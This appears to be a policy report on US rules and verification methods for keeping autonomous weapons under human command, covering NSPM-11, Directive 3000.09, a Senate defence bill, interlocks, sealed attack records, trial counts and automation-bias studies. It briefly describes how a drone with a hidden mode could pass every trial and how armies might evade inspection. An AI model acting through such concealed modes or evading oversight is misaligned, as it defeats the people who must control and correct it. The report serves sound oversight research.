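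The army's rule is a control condition that the buyer sets for the machine, so it still applies if the company replaces one AI model with another. Testers can try to make the drone fire without an order, and the army can reject the drone if they succeed. A seller's limit stops applying when the customer changes supplier, as the Pentagon's deal with OpenAI showed.

A buyer's condition also has a weakness, because it depends on the buyer wanting it. If an army prefers drones that strike without orders, its own specification will not stop it, and a limit set by the seller may be the only contractual obstacle left. A private company would then be deciding what a country's armed forces may do. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the dispute left open whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress should set limits on use.

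The Pentagon could also insist on "any lawful use" of a model and still refuse to buy a drone that fires without an order. Human Rights Watch took the rejection of Anthropic's terms as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The dispute alone is fairly weak evidence of that, because the Pentagon was objecting to a supplier's restrictions. The memo's treatment of testing as an obstacle is stronger evidence.

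In April the Pentagon approved, but did not publish, a change to the manual on how American forces choose targets. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the new text describes a future move from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones in which AI initiates them and people monitor, and that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". The manual calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That statement is about the present, so it is compatible with the manual's forecast.

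### Memorandum 11

On 5 June President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. It orders them to adopt AI faster and to make sure every system they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

It defines controllability as the ability to watch how a system works and what results, and to "take corrective action as needed". Of the terms used earlier, this is closest to human oversight. The definition does not require anyone to order an action, and it does not specify who does the monitoring or how quickly they must be able to act.

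If a munition without a radio link destroys the wrong truck, an analyst might study the footage the next morning and engineers might correct the software by the weekend. The munition would then arguably meet the definition, because someone monitored the outcome and took corrective action, even though nobody could have stopped the strike. A stricter official could reply that action was "needed" before the impact. The memorandum supports either reading, so a buyer who wants the strict one should put a time limit in the contract.

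The memorandum's only reference to human oversight is a complaint that America's competitors show little regard for it. It does make commanders and agency heads accountable, but for protecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, also reads that passage as concerning Americans' privacy and civil liberties. The memorandum comes closer to human command when it requires the new weapons directive to favour AI systems that "respect the chain of command", which it defines as the designated people through whom authority, direction and control pass. A drafter could build a strong rule on that phrase, such as requiring a weapon to identify the officer whose order it is carrying out, but the memorandum doesn't require this.

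Trump was more specific about vendors. Agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, or disable or degrade it. Companies also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule is reasonable, because a drone that its manufacturer can switch off during a battle endangers the soldiers relying on it. The Council on Foreign Relations observes that the clause settles in the government's favour who controls a system after delivery.

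The clause refers to companies and adversaries, so a commander can still have a stop button. DARPA's staff held the emergency stop in the desert race, and a weapon with that arrangement would comply. A drone that checks each order with a server run by its manufacturer probably would not, because the manufacturer could block every order by turning the server off. The army would have to run the server itself. The clause could also delay urgent repairs, because a company that finds a dangerous fault needs approval before changing the software. It is unclear whether a model "prevents use" if its developer has trained it to refuse certain requests.

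The memorandum requires agency heads, as far as the law permits, to terminate contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against these policies. They can terminate for default, when the company is at fault, or for convenience, which requires no fault. After the dispute with Anthropic, the more probable targets seem to be companies that insist on limits on how their products are used, though the rule could also punish a company that keeps delivering weapons nobody can control, because controllability is one of the policies.

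An agency can grant an exception for up to a year if national security requires it. The agency must report the exception to two White House advisers within 30 days. The civilian rules in M-25-21, by contrast, require a public summary of each waiver. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex and for standard AI testing methods that agencies are to publish "where appropriate", so other parts of it may not be public either.

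### The missing directive

The memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, and it requires a yearly review after that. No updated directive had appeared publicly by 4 December. The Pentagon may have finished one and kept it internal, because although it cleared the 2023 edition for public release, it has not published its new targeting manual. Until a new text appears, the 2023 edition is the one that companies and officials can read.

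The Pentagon has begun expanding its use of autonomous weapons ahead of the update. Vincent reported that the leaders of Project Agincourt, who are setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command, planned to confer with Congress on the command's buying powers by 31 December and to nominate its commander by 7 January 2027.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and a former Marine, had objected to the deadline a week after Trump set it. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks. He warned that weaker testing could lead to attacks on American troops or on civilians in allied countries. Allies might then close their bases or airspace to American forces, which would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident.

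This is a strong argument for testing, and it should appeal to people who care mainly about winning wars. It supports human command less directly, since an enemy can also deceive an operator. Gallego asked six sets of questions, including whether the Pentagon had assessed this danger and which staff were working to prevent civilian harm. He wanted answers by 26 June, but shortly after he wrote, NOTUS reported that he had received none. He did not ask the Pentagon to disclose how many weapons had gone through the senior reviews. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes the Pentagon as largely unforthcoming on that subject.

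Horowitz was less worried about the rewrite. He told NOTUS that he trusted the armed forces to put reliability first when they choose weapons to deploy. But he thought Congress should codify the human role in decisions to use force.

### The Senate's defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to do so in June, in its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027. The text draws mainly on a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, according to Liang, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The text also includes large parts of a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly. His phrase "ultimate human responsibility" appears in the title of the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), a separate bill introduced the day before Trump signed his memorandum.

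The draft keeps the standard of appropriate levels of human judgment and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force. It would bar lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). It would also forbid using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

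Liang lists the features a weapon would need. Operators must be able to supervise it, intervene or end an attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The weapon must give them adequate data while it works and keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets. NOTUS objects, largely correctly, that the bill does not describe what human judgment would look like. A procurement officer could turn the list into requirements and tests, but the list does not specify what the person has to know or decide before a strike.

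The bill also would not require a person to approve each attack. It would turn the existing senior reviews into law, and those reviews exist to approve weapons that can select targets themselves. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, therefore overstate the effect of Kelly's provision when they write that it would block the removal of people from the steps that lead to a strike. The committee also urged the Pentagon to make the most of autonomy.

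Putting the rules in statute would still make them much harder to remove. A defence secretary can rewrite a directive quickly, and Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that are not in a statute. Neither could remove a duty imposed by Congress unless the law allowed an exception. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology could be out of date in six months. That is a reason to keep technical details out of the law, but a duty to keep records or provide a way to stop an attack should stay relevant for longer.

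According to Liang, the Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that the weapons work as expected, even though the year's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. If Congress passes both the requirement and the cut, the office will have to examine more weapons with far fewer people.

The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against it because of its cost and the administration's conduct of the war with Iran. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that the full Senate failed to open debate on 14 July, by 50 votes to 46, also because of disputes over Iran and spending. On 22 July the House of Representatives passed its own version, which includes a programme for reporting AI incidents. But Liang found that the House committee's text mostly required the Pentagon to update its own directive and left it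 more discretion.

Congress had still not finished the bill in mid-November. Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle it together with defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. If the outgoing Congress runs out of time, the new one will need a new bill in January.

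### Evidence an outsider could check

The American texts differ in how much evidence they require, and in who gets to see it.

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Rule on the human role | Who receives evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | 2023 edition is the latest public one | Design must allow appropriate levels of human judgment | Pentagon testers and senior officials |
| January AI memo | Issued | None | Pentagon officials, mainly on speed and use |
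| "Any lawful use" term | Ordered for all AI service contracts | None beyond existing law | Nobody |
| Memorandum 11 | Issued, with the directive's update overdue | Systems must be controllable | Agencies, with test methods sent to the White House |
| Senate defence bill | Not law | Human judgment and ultimate human responsibility | The Pentagon, and Congress for incidents and some AI test details |

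The directive requires more evidence than any other text already in use. Its testers are separate from the company and from the unit that will fire the weapon, so they can make a real check. But they work for the department that wants to buy the weapon, and the directive gives neither Congress nor the public a right to see their findings.

Only the Senate bill would regularly send evidence outside the executive branch. According to NOTUS, the bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. It would also create a database of failures and near misses. Rocco, in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, counts the database among the bill's important steps. Congress could use the data to ask why a particular drone kept choosing the wrong targets.

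The bill would require records of how each weapon's software selected a target. Liang's account of the bill does not mention a record of who gave the order, when, or within what limits. An investigator could learn from the required records why a drone's software misidentified a delivery van as a missile launcher without learning who sent the drone.

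## Proving that a machine cannot act without an order

Even a record of who sent the drone would not show what it would have done without an order.

The claim that a drone strikes only under human command combines four claims: an authorised person gave the order, the drone could not have struck without it, the strike stayed within the order's limits on target, place and time, and the record of all this is complete and unaltered. A supplier can prove some of these but not others. A drone may receive a genuine order to attack a radar and then hit a bus, or it may wait for an order in every test but keep no record of who gave it. Even proof of all four would not show whether the person giving the order was really deciding anything.

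*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a report on how states could check each other's AI development, points out that a cheater will attack whichever check is least likely to catch him. His overall chance of getting caught is therefore no higher than his chance of being caught by that check. With drones, the hardest claim to prove is usually that the machine could not have struck without an order, because it concerns something that never happened.

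The buyer also has to specify which action needs an order. For an attack drone, it might be arming the warhead, and for a hospital robot, it might be unlocking the medicine drawer. If the rule covered every action, a nurse would have to approve each turn of the robot's wheels, which would make the robot useless.

### Signed orders

Most methods of proof rely on two common tools from cryptography. The first is the hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same code, changing a single letter gives a different one, and nobody can work back from the code to the file.

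Someone who signs messages digitally keeps a private key, a long secret number usually locked inside a chip, and gives out a matching public key. Her computer calculates each signature from the private key and the hash of the message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature came from that private key and that nobody has changed the message since.

A good order would specify the drone, the action, the target or area, and its expiry time. It would also carry a number that the drone accepts only once, because otherwise an enemy could record a genuine order and send it again. The drone would check all this before doing anything.

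A valid signature shows that somebody or something used an authorised key. But an officer can lend her key to a sergeant, and a program on her console can sign orders while the room is empty. *A-Tag* (Gharib, Burns and Zizi, 2026) describes this second problem for ordinary documents. Its phone prototype signs a file only after motion sensors detect the tiny muscle movements a person makes even when almost still.

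In earlier tests, the movement detector wrongly accepted roughly nine of 61,000 attempts on Android phones (about 0.015 per cent) and none of 40,000 on Apple's. These figures are encouraging, but Gharib and colleagues work for the vendor and assume that an attacker can't tamper with the detector's software. The prototype also deliberately avoids identifying the person, so an army would need both a key assigned to a particular officer and a check that a person was present when the console used it.

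### A lock between the computer and the warhead

A signed order proves little if the drone can also strike without one. Preventing that requires an interlock, a device that blocks an action until some condition holds. A microwave oven has one that cuts the power when the door opens.

In an attack drone, a small separate chip could control the circuit that arms the warhead. The main computer would fly the drone and look for targets but have no wire to that circuit. The chip would hold the public keys of authorised officers and close the circuit only after verifying an officer's signature on an order. If jamming cut the link before an order arrived, the warhead would stay unarmed.

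*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) calls this property "non-self-execution", meaning that an AI model's output cannot directly trigger force. It rejects having a "human in the loop" as too weak a safeguard, because a person can be present in the process without the design giving her any authority.

An interlock also makes design inspection much easier. Nobody can be sure what target-recognition software will do by reading its code, but a chip that checks a signature and closes a switch can be simple enough for a laboratory to examine thoroughly. For its *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation*, the German institute Fraunhofer AISEC tested a civilian open-source security chip by deliberately causing faults and looking for secrets that leaked through its physical behaviour. Other laboratories can repeat the work because the chip's design is public. A weapons interlock could be tested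 in the same way.

Inspectors also need a clear rule to check the design against. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues found in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) that engineers could not yet turn written standards into specifications precise enough for software to check, and that most standards said little about autonomy. A rule about an interlock avoids much of this difficulty because it concerns only keys, orders and a circuit.

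Design inspection can find a second wire to the warhead, a maintenance mode that skips the check, or a factory key that nobody removed. It doesn't show that every delivered drone matches the design, or will still match it after a month at the front. A mechanic might bridge the switch with a piece of wire. A seal would reveal this if someone examined the drone afterwards, but an attack drone doesn't come back. A heavy drone can also kill by flying into somebody with its warhead unarmed, so a rule about arming doesn't cover every use of force.

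The interlock can help keep a strike within its order because its chip can compare the time and place in the order with its own clock and position, although an enemy can falsify satellite signals. The chip can't tell a tank from a bus without a camera and recognition software, and with them it can make the same mistakes as the main computer. Proof that a strike stayed within its order will therefore be stronger for time and place than for the identity of the target.

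*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious version that would check each act of an AI system against signed legal instructions. Some types of attack would need approval from several officers, so hacking a single console would not be enough to authorise them. If communications failed, a drone would keep to the area, period and types of target its commander had set. This could enforce the kind of advance directive Devitt suggests.

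Blycha and colleagues' interlock is a software plug-in, with hardware enforcement added for physical machines. The hardware matters more on a weapon, because anyone able to replace a drone's software could remove the plug-in. They list a formal specification and empirical validation among their open questions, so the proposal is far from ready to use as an acceptance test.

### Sealing the record of an attack

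In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) were pessimistic about checking weapons in advance. They warned that if a weapon can already find, track and rank targets and only waits for a "go" signal, converting it to full autonomy "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch". Converting a remotely controlled vehicle with good sensors might take only new software.

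They considered it virtually impossible to prove that software has no option to act autonomously, and expected armies to reject the necessary inspections as far too intrusive. Altmann (2024) adds in *Verification Is Possible* that even after a successful inspection, an army could quickly upload a different version. The European Defence Fund asks only for the "possibility" of control, which is much easier to prove.

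Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed checking each attack afterwards, under a treaty that would require a human decision for each one and be monitored by an international body.

Suppose a remotely operated vehicle carries a missile that won't work without two physical keys, one held by the operator and one by the responsible commander. Each key carries a code that identifies its holder. The console records the video and data shown to the operator, her commands, and a camera view of her hands on the controls. When she orders an attack, the console saves the part of the recording that covers her choice of target and her command, and her country keeps it.

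A "glass box" on the console then calculates a hash of that recording and stores it with the time of the command. The box is called "glass" because its hardware and software are open to inspection. Gubrud and Altmann call the hash and time together a "use of force identifier".

A second glass box, on the vehicle, detects the launch at 14:05:13 and stores that time with a hash of the vehicle's data. Immediately after the engagement, the console sends its identifier to the vehicle's box, showing that the two were in contact.

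Inspectors visit from time to time, check that the boxes work and copy the codes. Neither the inspectors nor a spy who stole the codes could learn anything about the attack from them. If somebody later suspects that the vehicle acted alone, the international body asks for the original recording and calculates its hash. If the hash matches the stored code, nobody has changed the recording since the attack. The inspectors can then look at what the operator saw and did, and confirm that her order came before the launch.

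The country thus commits itself to one version of events before it knows whether anyone will ask, but does not have to disclose it during the fighting. Altmann expects the delay to last months, and probably not much more than a year. Inspectors could pick attacks at random or pick suspicious ones, such as those with a reaction too fast for a person or a swarm that split into more groups than the available operators could control.

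The hash can't show that the recording was honest. An army could stage the video, although the data from the vehicle would have to match it. The timestamps can also mislead. If the vehicle's clock runs five seconds fast, a launch that happened two seconds before the order will appear to follow it. Even with accurate clocks, the record can show only that the order came before the launch. A missile that left at 14:05:13 might have left then without an order, so showing that the weapon needed one requires an interlock.

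Missing records are harder to catch than altered ones. Engineers can chain a log by putting the hash of each entry into the next, as Blycha and colleagues propose. Deleting an entry from the middle then breaks the chain. Deleting the most recent entries leaves the chain intact, so no one can detect it unless an outsider already holds a hash of one of the deleted entries. A weapon that an army never registered has no glass box.

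Wreckage can fill some of these gaps. Kallenborn (2025) argues in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that a drone with no means of receiving commands probably operated autonomously, and that one without a specialised AI chip probably did not. Finding such a chip is much weaker evidence, since a person may still have chosen the target. Encryption and self-destruct devices can also frustrate investigators. In the Zaporizhzhia case, investigators had wreckage but no record from the Russian side to compare it with.

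The scheme works better for a vehicle that returns to base than for a loitering munition, which destroys its glass box when it attacks. Altmann suggests that such a weapon send its data to the control station just before the attack, where a computer would calculate and store both hashes. This requires a working link, so it would fail under jamming. The treaty that the scheme assumes would prohibit a munition sent to search an area, but a procurement rule could accept advance orders and require the army to seal the order and its limits before launch. Altmann says the scheme still needs development and testing, including a systematic study of how armies might cheat.

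### Keeping the approved software in place

Inspectors need to know that a drone still runs the software they approved months earlier. Remote attestation lets them check this from a distance. A protected part of the drone's chip calculates a hash of the installed software, signs it and sends it to the inspectors, who compare it with the hash of the version they approved.

*Privaros* (2020) describes a prototype for delivery drones that can show an aviation authority, or the owner of a site the drone enters, that the drone started up with approved software. The prototype does not protect against sophisticated attacks on the operating system later in the flight, though other researchers had developed defences that engineers could add.

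Proof of execution covers what the software does after start-up. *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (2019) addresses the danger that a hacked controller can fake sensor readings or ignore commands. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) describes the usual steps. The inspector sends the device a new challenge, and the device runs a specified program while a protected component checks for interference. If the program finishes properly, the component produces a proof tied to that challenge. The inspector then knows that the approved program produced the result, but not that the program is a good one, so a drone could produce a valid proof after running software that strikes without a human order.

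Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose building such checks into the most powerful AI chips. Each chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which monitors all data going in and out. The processor could sign statements about how the AI chip had been used, or enforce rules on its use. Tampering with the enclosure would erase the secret signing key.

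*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a useful control on updates, in which the processor could refuse new software unless a set number of named parties had signed it. A drone's interlock might require signatures from any two of the manufacturer, the army and an independent laboratory. Neither the manufacturer nor the army could then remove the interlock alone, but they could still do it together, so a buyer who wants the laboratory to have a veto would have to make its signature compulsory. The drawback is delay, because urgent repairs need the same signatures.

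The paper also suggests licences that expire, so that a chip stops working if its owner doesn't install required updates. This might suit a data centre, but an army would probably refuse a drone that could stop working during a war because a licence had not arrived.

All this work is mainly about data centres. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider whether states could use the technology to prove that their drones need a human in the loop, and call the idea "quite speculative". An army might swap the chip for an unrestricted one when war broke out, which Petrie and colleagues describe as very difficult to prevent. It is also unclear how to turn a promise about human involvement into a rule that a chip can check without revealing how the rest of the weapon works.

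Some components exist, such as security chips and encrypted computing for data centres, but when these papers appeared the complete system had not been built into a working drone or even a finished data-centre device. *Technical Options* estimates that development would cost $10 million to $100 million. Building the enclosure and having outside experts attack it were still future work.

### How many trials are enough

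The most direct way to test whether a drone will strike without an order is to place a target its software recognises in front of it, cut the radio link and withhold the order. In other trials, testers can send a forged order, an expired one, an order for a different drone, or a recording of an earlier order. The drone needs a real opportunity to strike in every trial, because if it never detected the target, holding fire does not show that it needs a valid order.

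If the drone strikes without an order in a share p of such trials, the chance of seeing no unordered strike in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01 and n = 299, that chance is 4.95 per cent, and it is smaller for any higher p. Testers who see no unordered strike in 299 trials can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent takes 2,995 trials with no unordered strike. As a rough rule, the number of trials needed is 3 divided by the limit.

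The table applies these limits to the 6,500 loitering munitions in Germany's first orders with Stark and Helsing, assuming that each drone encounters the trial conditions once.

| Upper limit on the rate | Clean trials needed | Unordered strikes at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 325 |
| 1% | 299 | 65 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6 or 7 |

Sixty-five unordered strikes would be a disaster, so a buyer of thousands of drones should want the lower limit. At the $5,500 target price in the Drone Dominance Program, 299 drones for the trials would cost about $1.6 million and 2,995 would cost about $16.5 million, before staff and the test range. A drone that passes does nothing and survives, so the army could keep most of them, which reduces the cost of testing.

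The contract should also specify what happens after a failure. If the drone strikes once without an order, testers need 473 trials in total to support the 1 per cent limit, and they have to set that rule in advance. If the company fixes the fault after trial 200 and continues to trial 299, it is no longer testing the same drone and should restart the count.

Independence between trials is hard to achieve. If testers fly one drone 299 times over the same field in the same weather, its software will receive nearly the same images and will probably do the same thing each time. Testers need to vary the drones, sites, targets and kinds of interference.

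The limit also applies only to the mix of conditions that the testers used. If they divide 299 trials equally among desert, forest, town, snow and darkness, each condition gets about 60, which supports a limit no lower than about 5 per cent. An enemy who discovers that the drone misbehaves in snow will attack more often in snow, and the limit for the whole mix would then no longer apply.

No number of trials will reliably expose a hidden mode. A drone programmed to strike without an order after a certain date, or beyond a certain line on the map, would pass all 2,995 trials. Finding that mode requires inspecting the design, and an interlock would stop it from working. Gharib and colleagues likewise report no false acceptances in 40,000 attempts on Apple devices. If those attempts were independent, they support an upper limit of about 0.0075 per cent on the false acceptance rate, but only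 for the kinds of imitation that the testers tried.

Trials run before a software update are, strictly, evidence only about the old version. Directive 3000.09 leaves testers to decide how much to retest, and an interlock would make that decision easier. If engineers change the navigation software and the hash of the interlock's software stays the same, testers can keep much of their evidence, because the new code has no connection to the arming circuit. They would still have to retest any change in how orders reach the interlock. Without an interlock, every improvement in target recognition could require testers to start the trials over.

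### Permission for one robot, one task and one site

Software changes are a bigger problem in civilian robots, because some keep learning after delivery. In *ARC*, Eide and Holt (2026) propose a scheme, Autonomous Robotics Compliance, under which a robot's permission to work depends on its record at one workplace. The scheme has three layers: a safety test of the robot's AI model, an independent test of the whole robot, and an authorisation for one robot to do one type of task at one site. Eide and Holt call the authorisation a "grant", but it involves no money.

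A robot authorised to deliver meals in one care home would not be authorised to deliver them in another, or to hand out medicine in the same one. If a resident asked it for insulin, it should refuse and call a nurse. The site's operator and a named responsible person would issue the authorisation. This comes close to human command exercised through limits set in advance.

In the care-home example, the robot would start under close supervision. To work more independently, it would need at least 400 supervised hours, no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, correct use of its fallback procedure in 98 per cent of cases, and no unresolved serious incident. Robots that learn on site could not reach the highest level of autonomy available to those with fixed software. A robot that learned from a whole fleet would have a lower limit still, unless each site controlled its updates. Any robot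 whose performance later fell short would automatically drop one level.

The permitted rate of 0.25 interventions per 100 hours allows one intervention in 400 hours. If interventions occur independently at a steady rate, 400 hours without one would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the permitted rate. Showing that it is below 0.25 with the same confidence would take about 1,200 hours without an intervention. Eide and Holt acknowledge that nobody has validated their proposed thresholds.

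ARC's best idea is that evidence from one place shouldn't automatically count in another. A hospital could write that rule into a purchase contract today. But the scheme mostly governs what the robot is permitted to do, so a hospital that wants to be sure the medicine drawer stays shut would still need to lock it.

The scheme has had no field test. The paper is an unreviewed preprint from Wybe Labs, the company that designed two of the three layers, and its care-home case is hypothetical. Eide and Holt suggest storing hashes of certificates on a blockchain, a shared public log, but they point out that an unaltered certificate doesn't show that the test behind it was valid.

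### Secrecy, cost and the choice of inspector

An army will not let outsiders study its targeting software, with good reason, because an enemy who knew how a drone recognises tanks could disguise them. A separate interlock helps reconcile secrecy with inspection, since the army can let a laboratory examine the interlock and keep the rest of the drone secret, provided inspectors can still trace every connection to the warhead. The army can likewise share hashes of its attack recordings and keep the recordings secret, but only until someone asks for the originals. If the army then refuses, inspectors may reasonably suspect a violation but cannot prove it.

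Altmann thinks a lack of political will is the main obstacle to his scheme, because rival states would have to accept it. Procurement avoids part of this problem. A defence ministry does not need Russia's or China's agreement to specify glass boxes, refuse drones that lack them and order its units to keep the recordings. This would provide evidence about that country's weapons but not about its enemies'.

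Altmann also expects the extra cost to be negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining remotely operated weapons. Armed forces already record their remote attacks, and hashing software is widely used. He is probably right about a large drone that flies for years. A secure chip, a tamper-resistant case and extra testing would be a larger share of the price of a $5,500 munition. If they added 10 per cent, an order of 8,500 would cost about $4.7 million more. The buyer could save money by leaving out the glass box on the munition and keeping the interlock.

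A ministry's own test centre reports to the buyer, as the Pentagon's testers do. An outside laboratory with security clearance would be more independent, though less so if the manufacturer chose and paid it.

Aarne and Petrie suggest sending guarantee processors to test laboratories at random, so that a manufacturer can't predict who will examine which chip. They calculate that inspectors who examine one chip in 1,000 have a 63 per cent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised chips. A drone buyer could do the same by picking drones at random from the delivered stock instead of accepting samples from the factory.

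Someone other than the army should also hold the hashes of its attack records. A parliamentary inspector or an audit office could store them without learning military secrets, and could later check whether a recording given to an inquiry was the one the army sealed on the day of the attack.

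## Whether the person giving the order is deciding

A complete and unaltered record of an attack can show that an authorised operator approved it at 14:05:11, but not whether she studied the target or pressed the button out of habit, as she had for the previous forty targets.

Such an approval can hide two problems. One is nominal oversight, where she had no real chance to change the outcome. The arrangement is then at fault, and a more careful person in her position would do no better. The other is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, which affects even people who have the time and authority to refuse. They may act on wrong advice, or fail to act because the machine gave no alert. People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

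### Forty-one policies on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official texts about algorithms in government. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that an official keeps discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having a clerk approve every result. The seven stricter texts are meant to prevent this, but none defines "meaningful".

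Green found little evidence that people can do what these policies expect. London police officers judged matches from a live facial recognition system correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. In some experiments, explaining an algorithm's output made people trust it more even when it was wrong. Part of the difficulty is that agencies buy an algorithm that predicts better than their staff and then expect the same staff to catch its mistakes.

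He also objects that these policies shift blame. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. A ministry that buys poor targeting software could blame the drone operator in the same way.

Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that it suits the decision and that people can oversee it. Developers would first test laypeople in a laboratory, where mistakes do little harm, and then the practitioners who will use the system. The agency would publish its case, wait for approval from the public or an elected body, and keep monitoring the system after adoption. A defence ministry couldn't publish everything, but it could show the results to a parliamentary committee with security clearance.

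Most of Green's evidence comes from courts, policing and laboratory experiments, so it may not apply to trained drone crews. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task, and the evidence was much weaker where experts did tasks close to their real work. Crews might therefore do better than Green's sources suggest, but a buyer won't know until somebody tests them.

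### Aircraft recognition in seven seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task closer to military work. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. A supposed teammate, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then usually offered an identification, which was sometimes wrong, and participants could change their answer.

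Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the cases where they received advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate was 20 per cent among people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent among those with some knowledge and 16 per cent among those who knew most. A little knowledge may therefore make people too trusting, but these figures don't measure automation bias directly, since some of the advice was right. The participants also had good reason to want help, because on average they had identified only 2.65 of five practice pictures correctly, barely better than guessing.

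In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same exercise. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covers only AI advice on the easier pictures, where participants could check the answer themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
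|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to the AI's correct answer, as a share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets did clearly better, but they still switched to the wrong answer about one in every twelve times they received wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the difference. The difference remained after they adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but the cadets took the test three years later and may differ from the public in other ways. The last row is hard to interpret because a participant who kept her first answer may have distrusted the AI or felt confident.

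The experiment may also make supervision look easier than it is, because participants had to give their own answer before they saw the advice. Green lists answering first among the few measures that seem to help. An operator whose screen shows a lorry already labelled "missile launcher" sees the software's answer before forming her own. Where there is time, a buyer could require the software to hide its label until the operator has entered hers.

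### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in separate incidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures, including errors in the automated identification of aircraft and a habit of leaving the system in its automatic settings.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado. The operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). The Army then ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone took a deliberate step.

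In the second incident, a tactical director ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The system already had a target, so the change of status made it fire. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot in the rush. Automation bias doesn't explain this mistake very well, because the director had not accepted a recommendation to fire. A log would have recorded a genuine order from an authorised person, and an interlock that required the "ready" order would not have stopped the launch.

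A human decision can also make things worse. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### Estimating the person's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to calculate how much a person contributes to an outcome. Suppose software labels each object as a target or a non-target, and an operator then decides whether to attack. If Y is the label and Z is the outcome, the operator's share is

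Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Z) is an outsider's uncertainty about whether an attack will follow, and H(Z|Y) is her remaining uncertainty after she sees the label. For an event with probability p, entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

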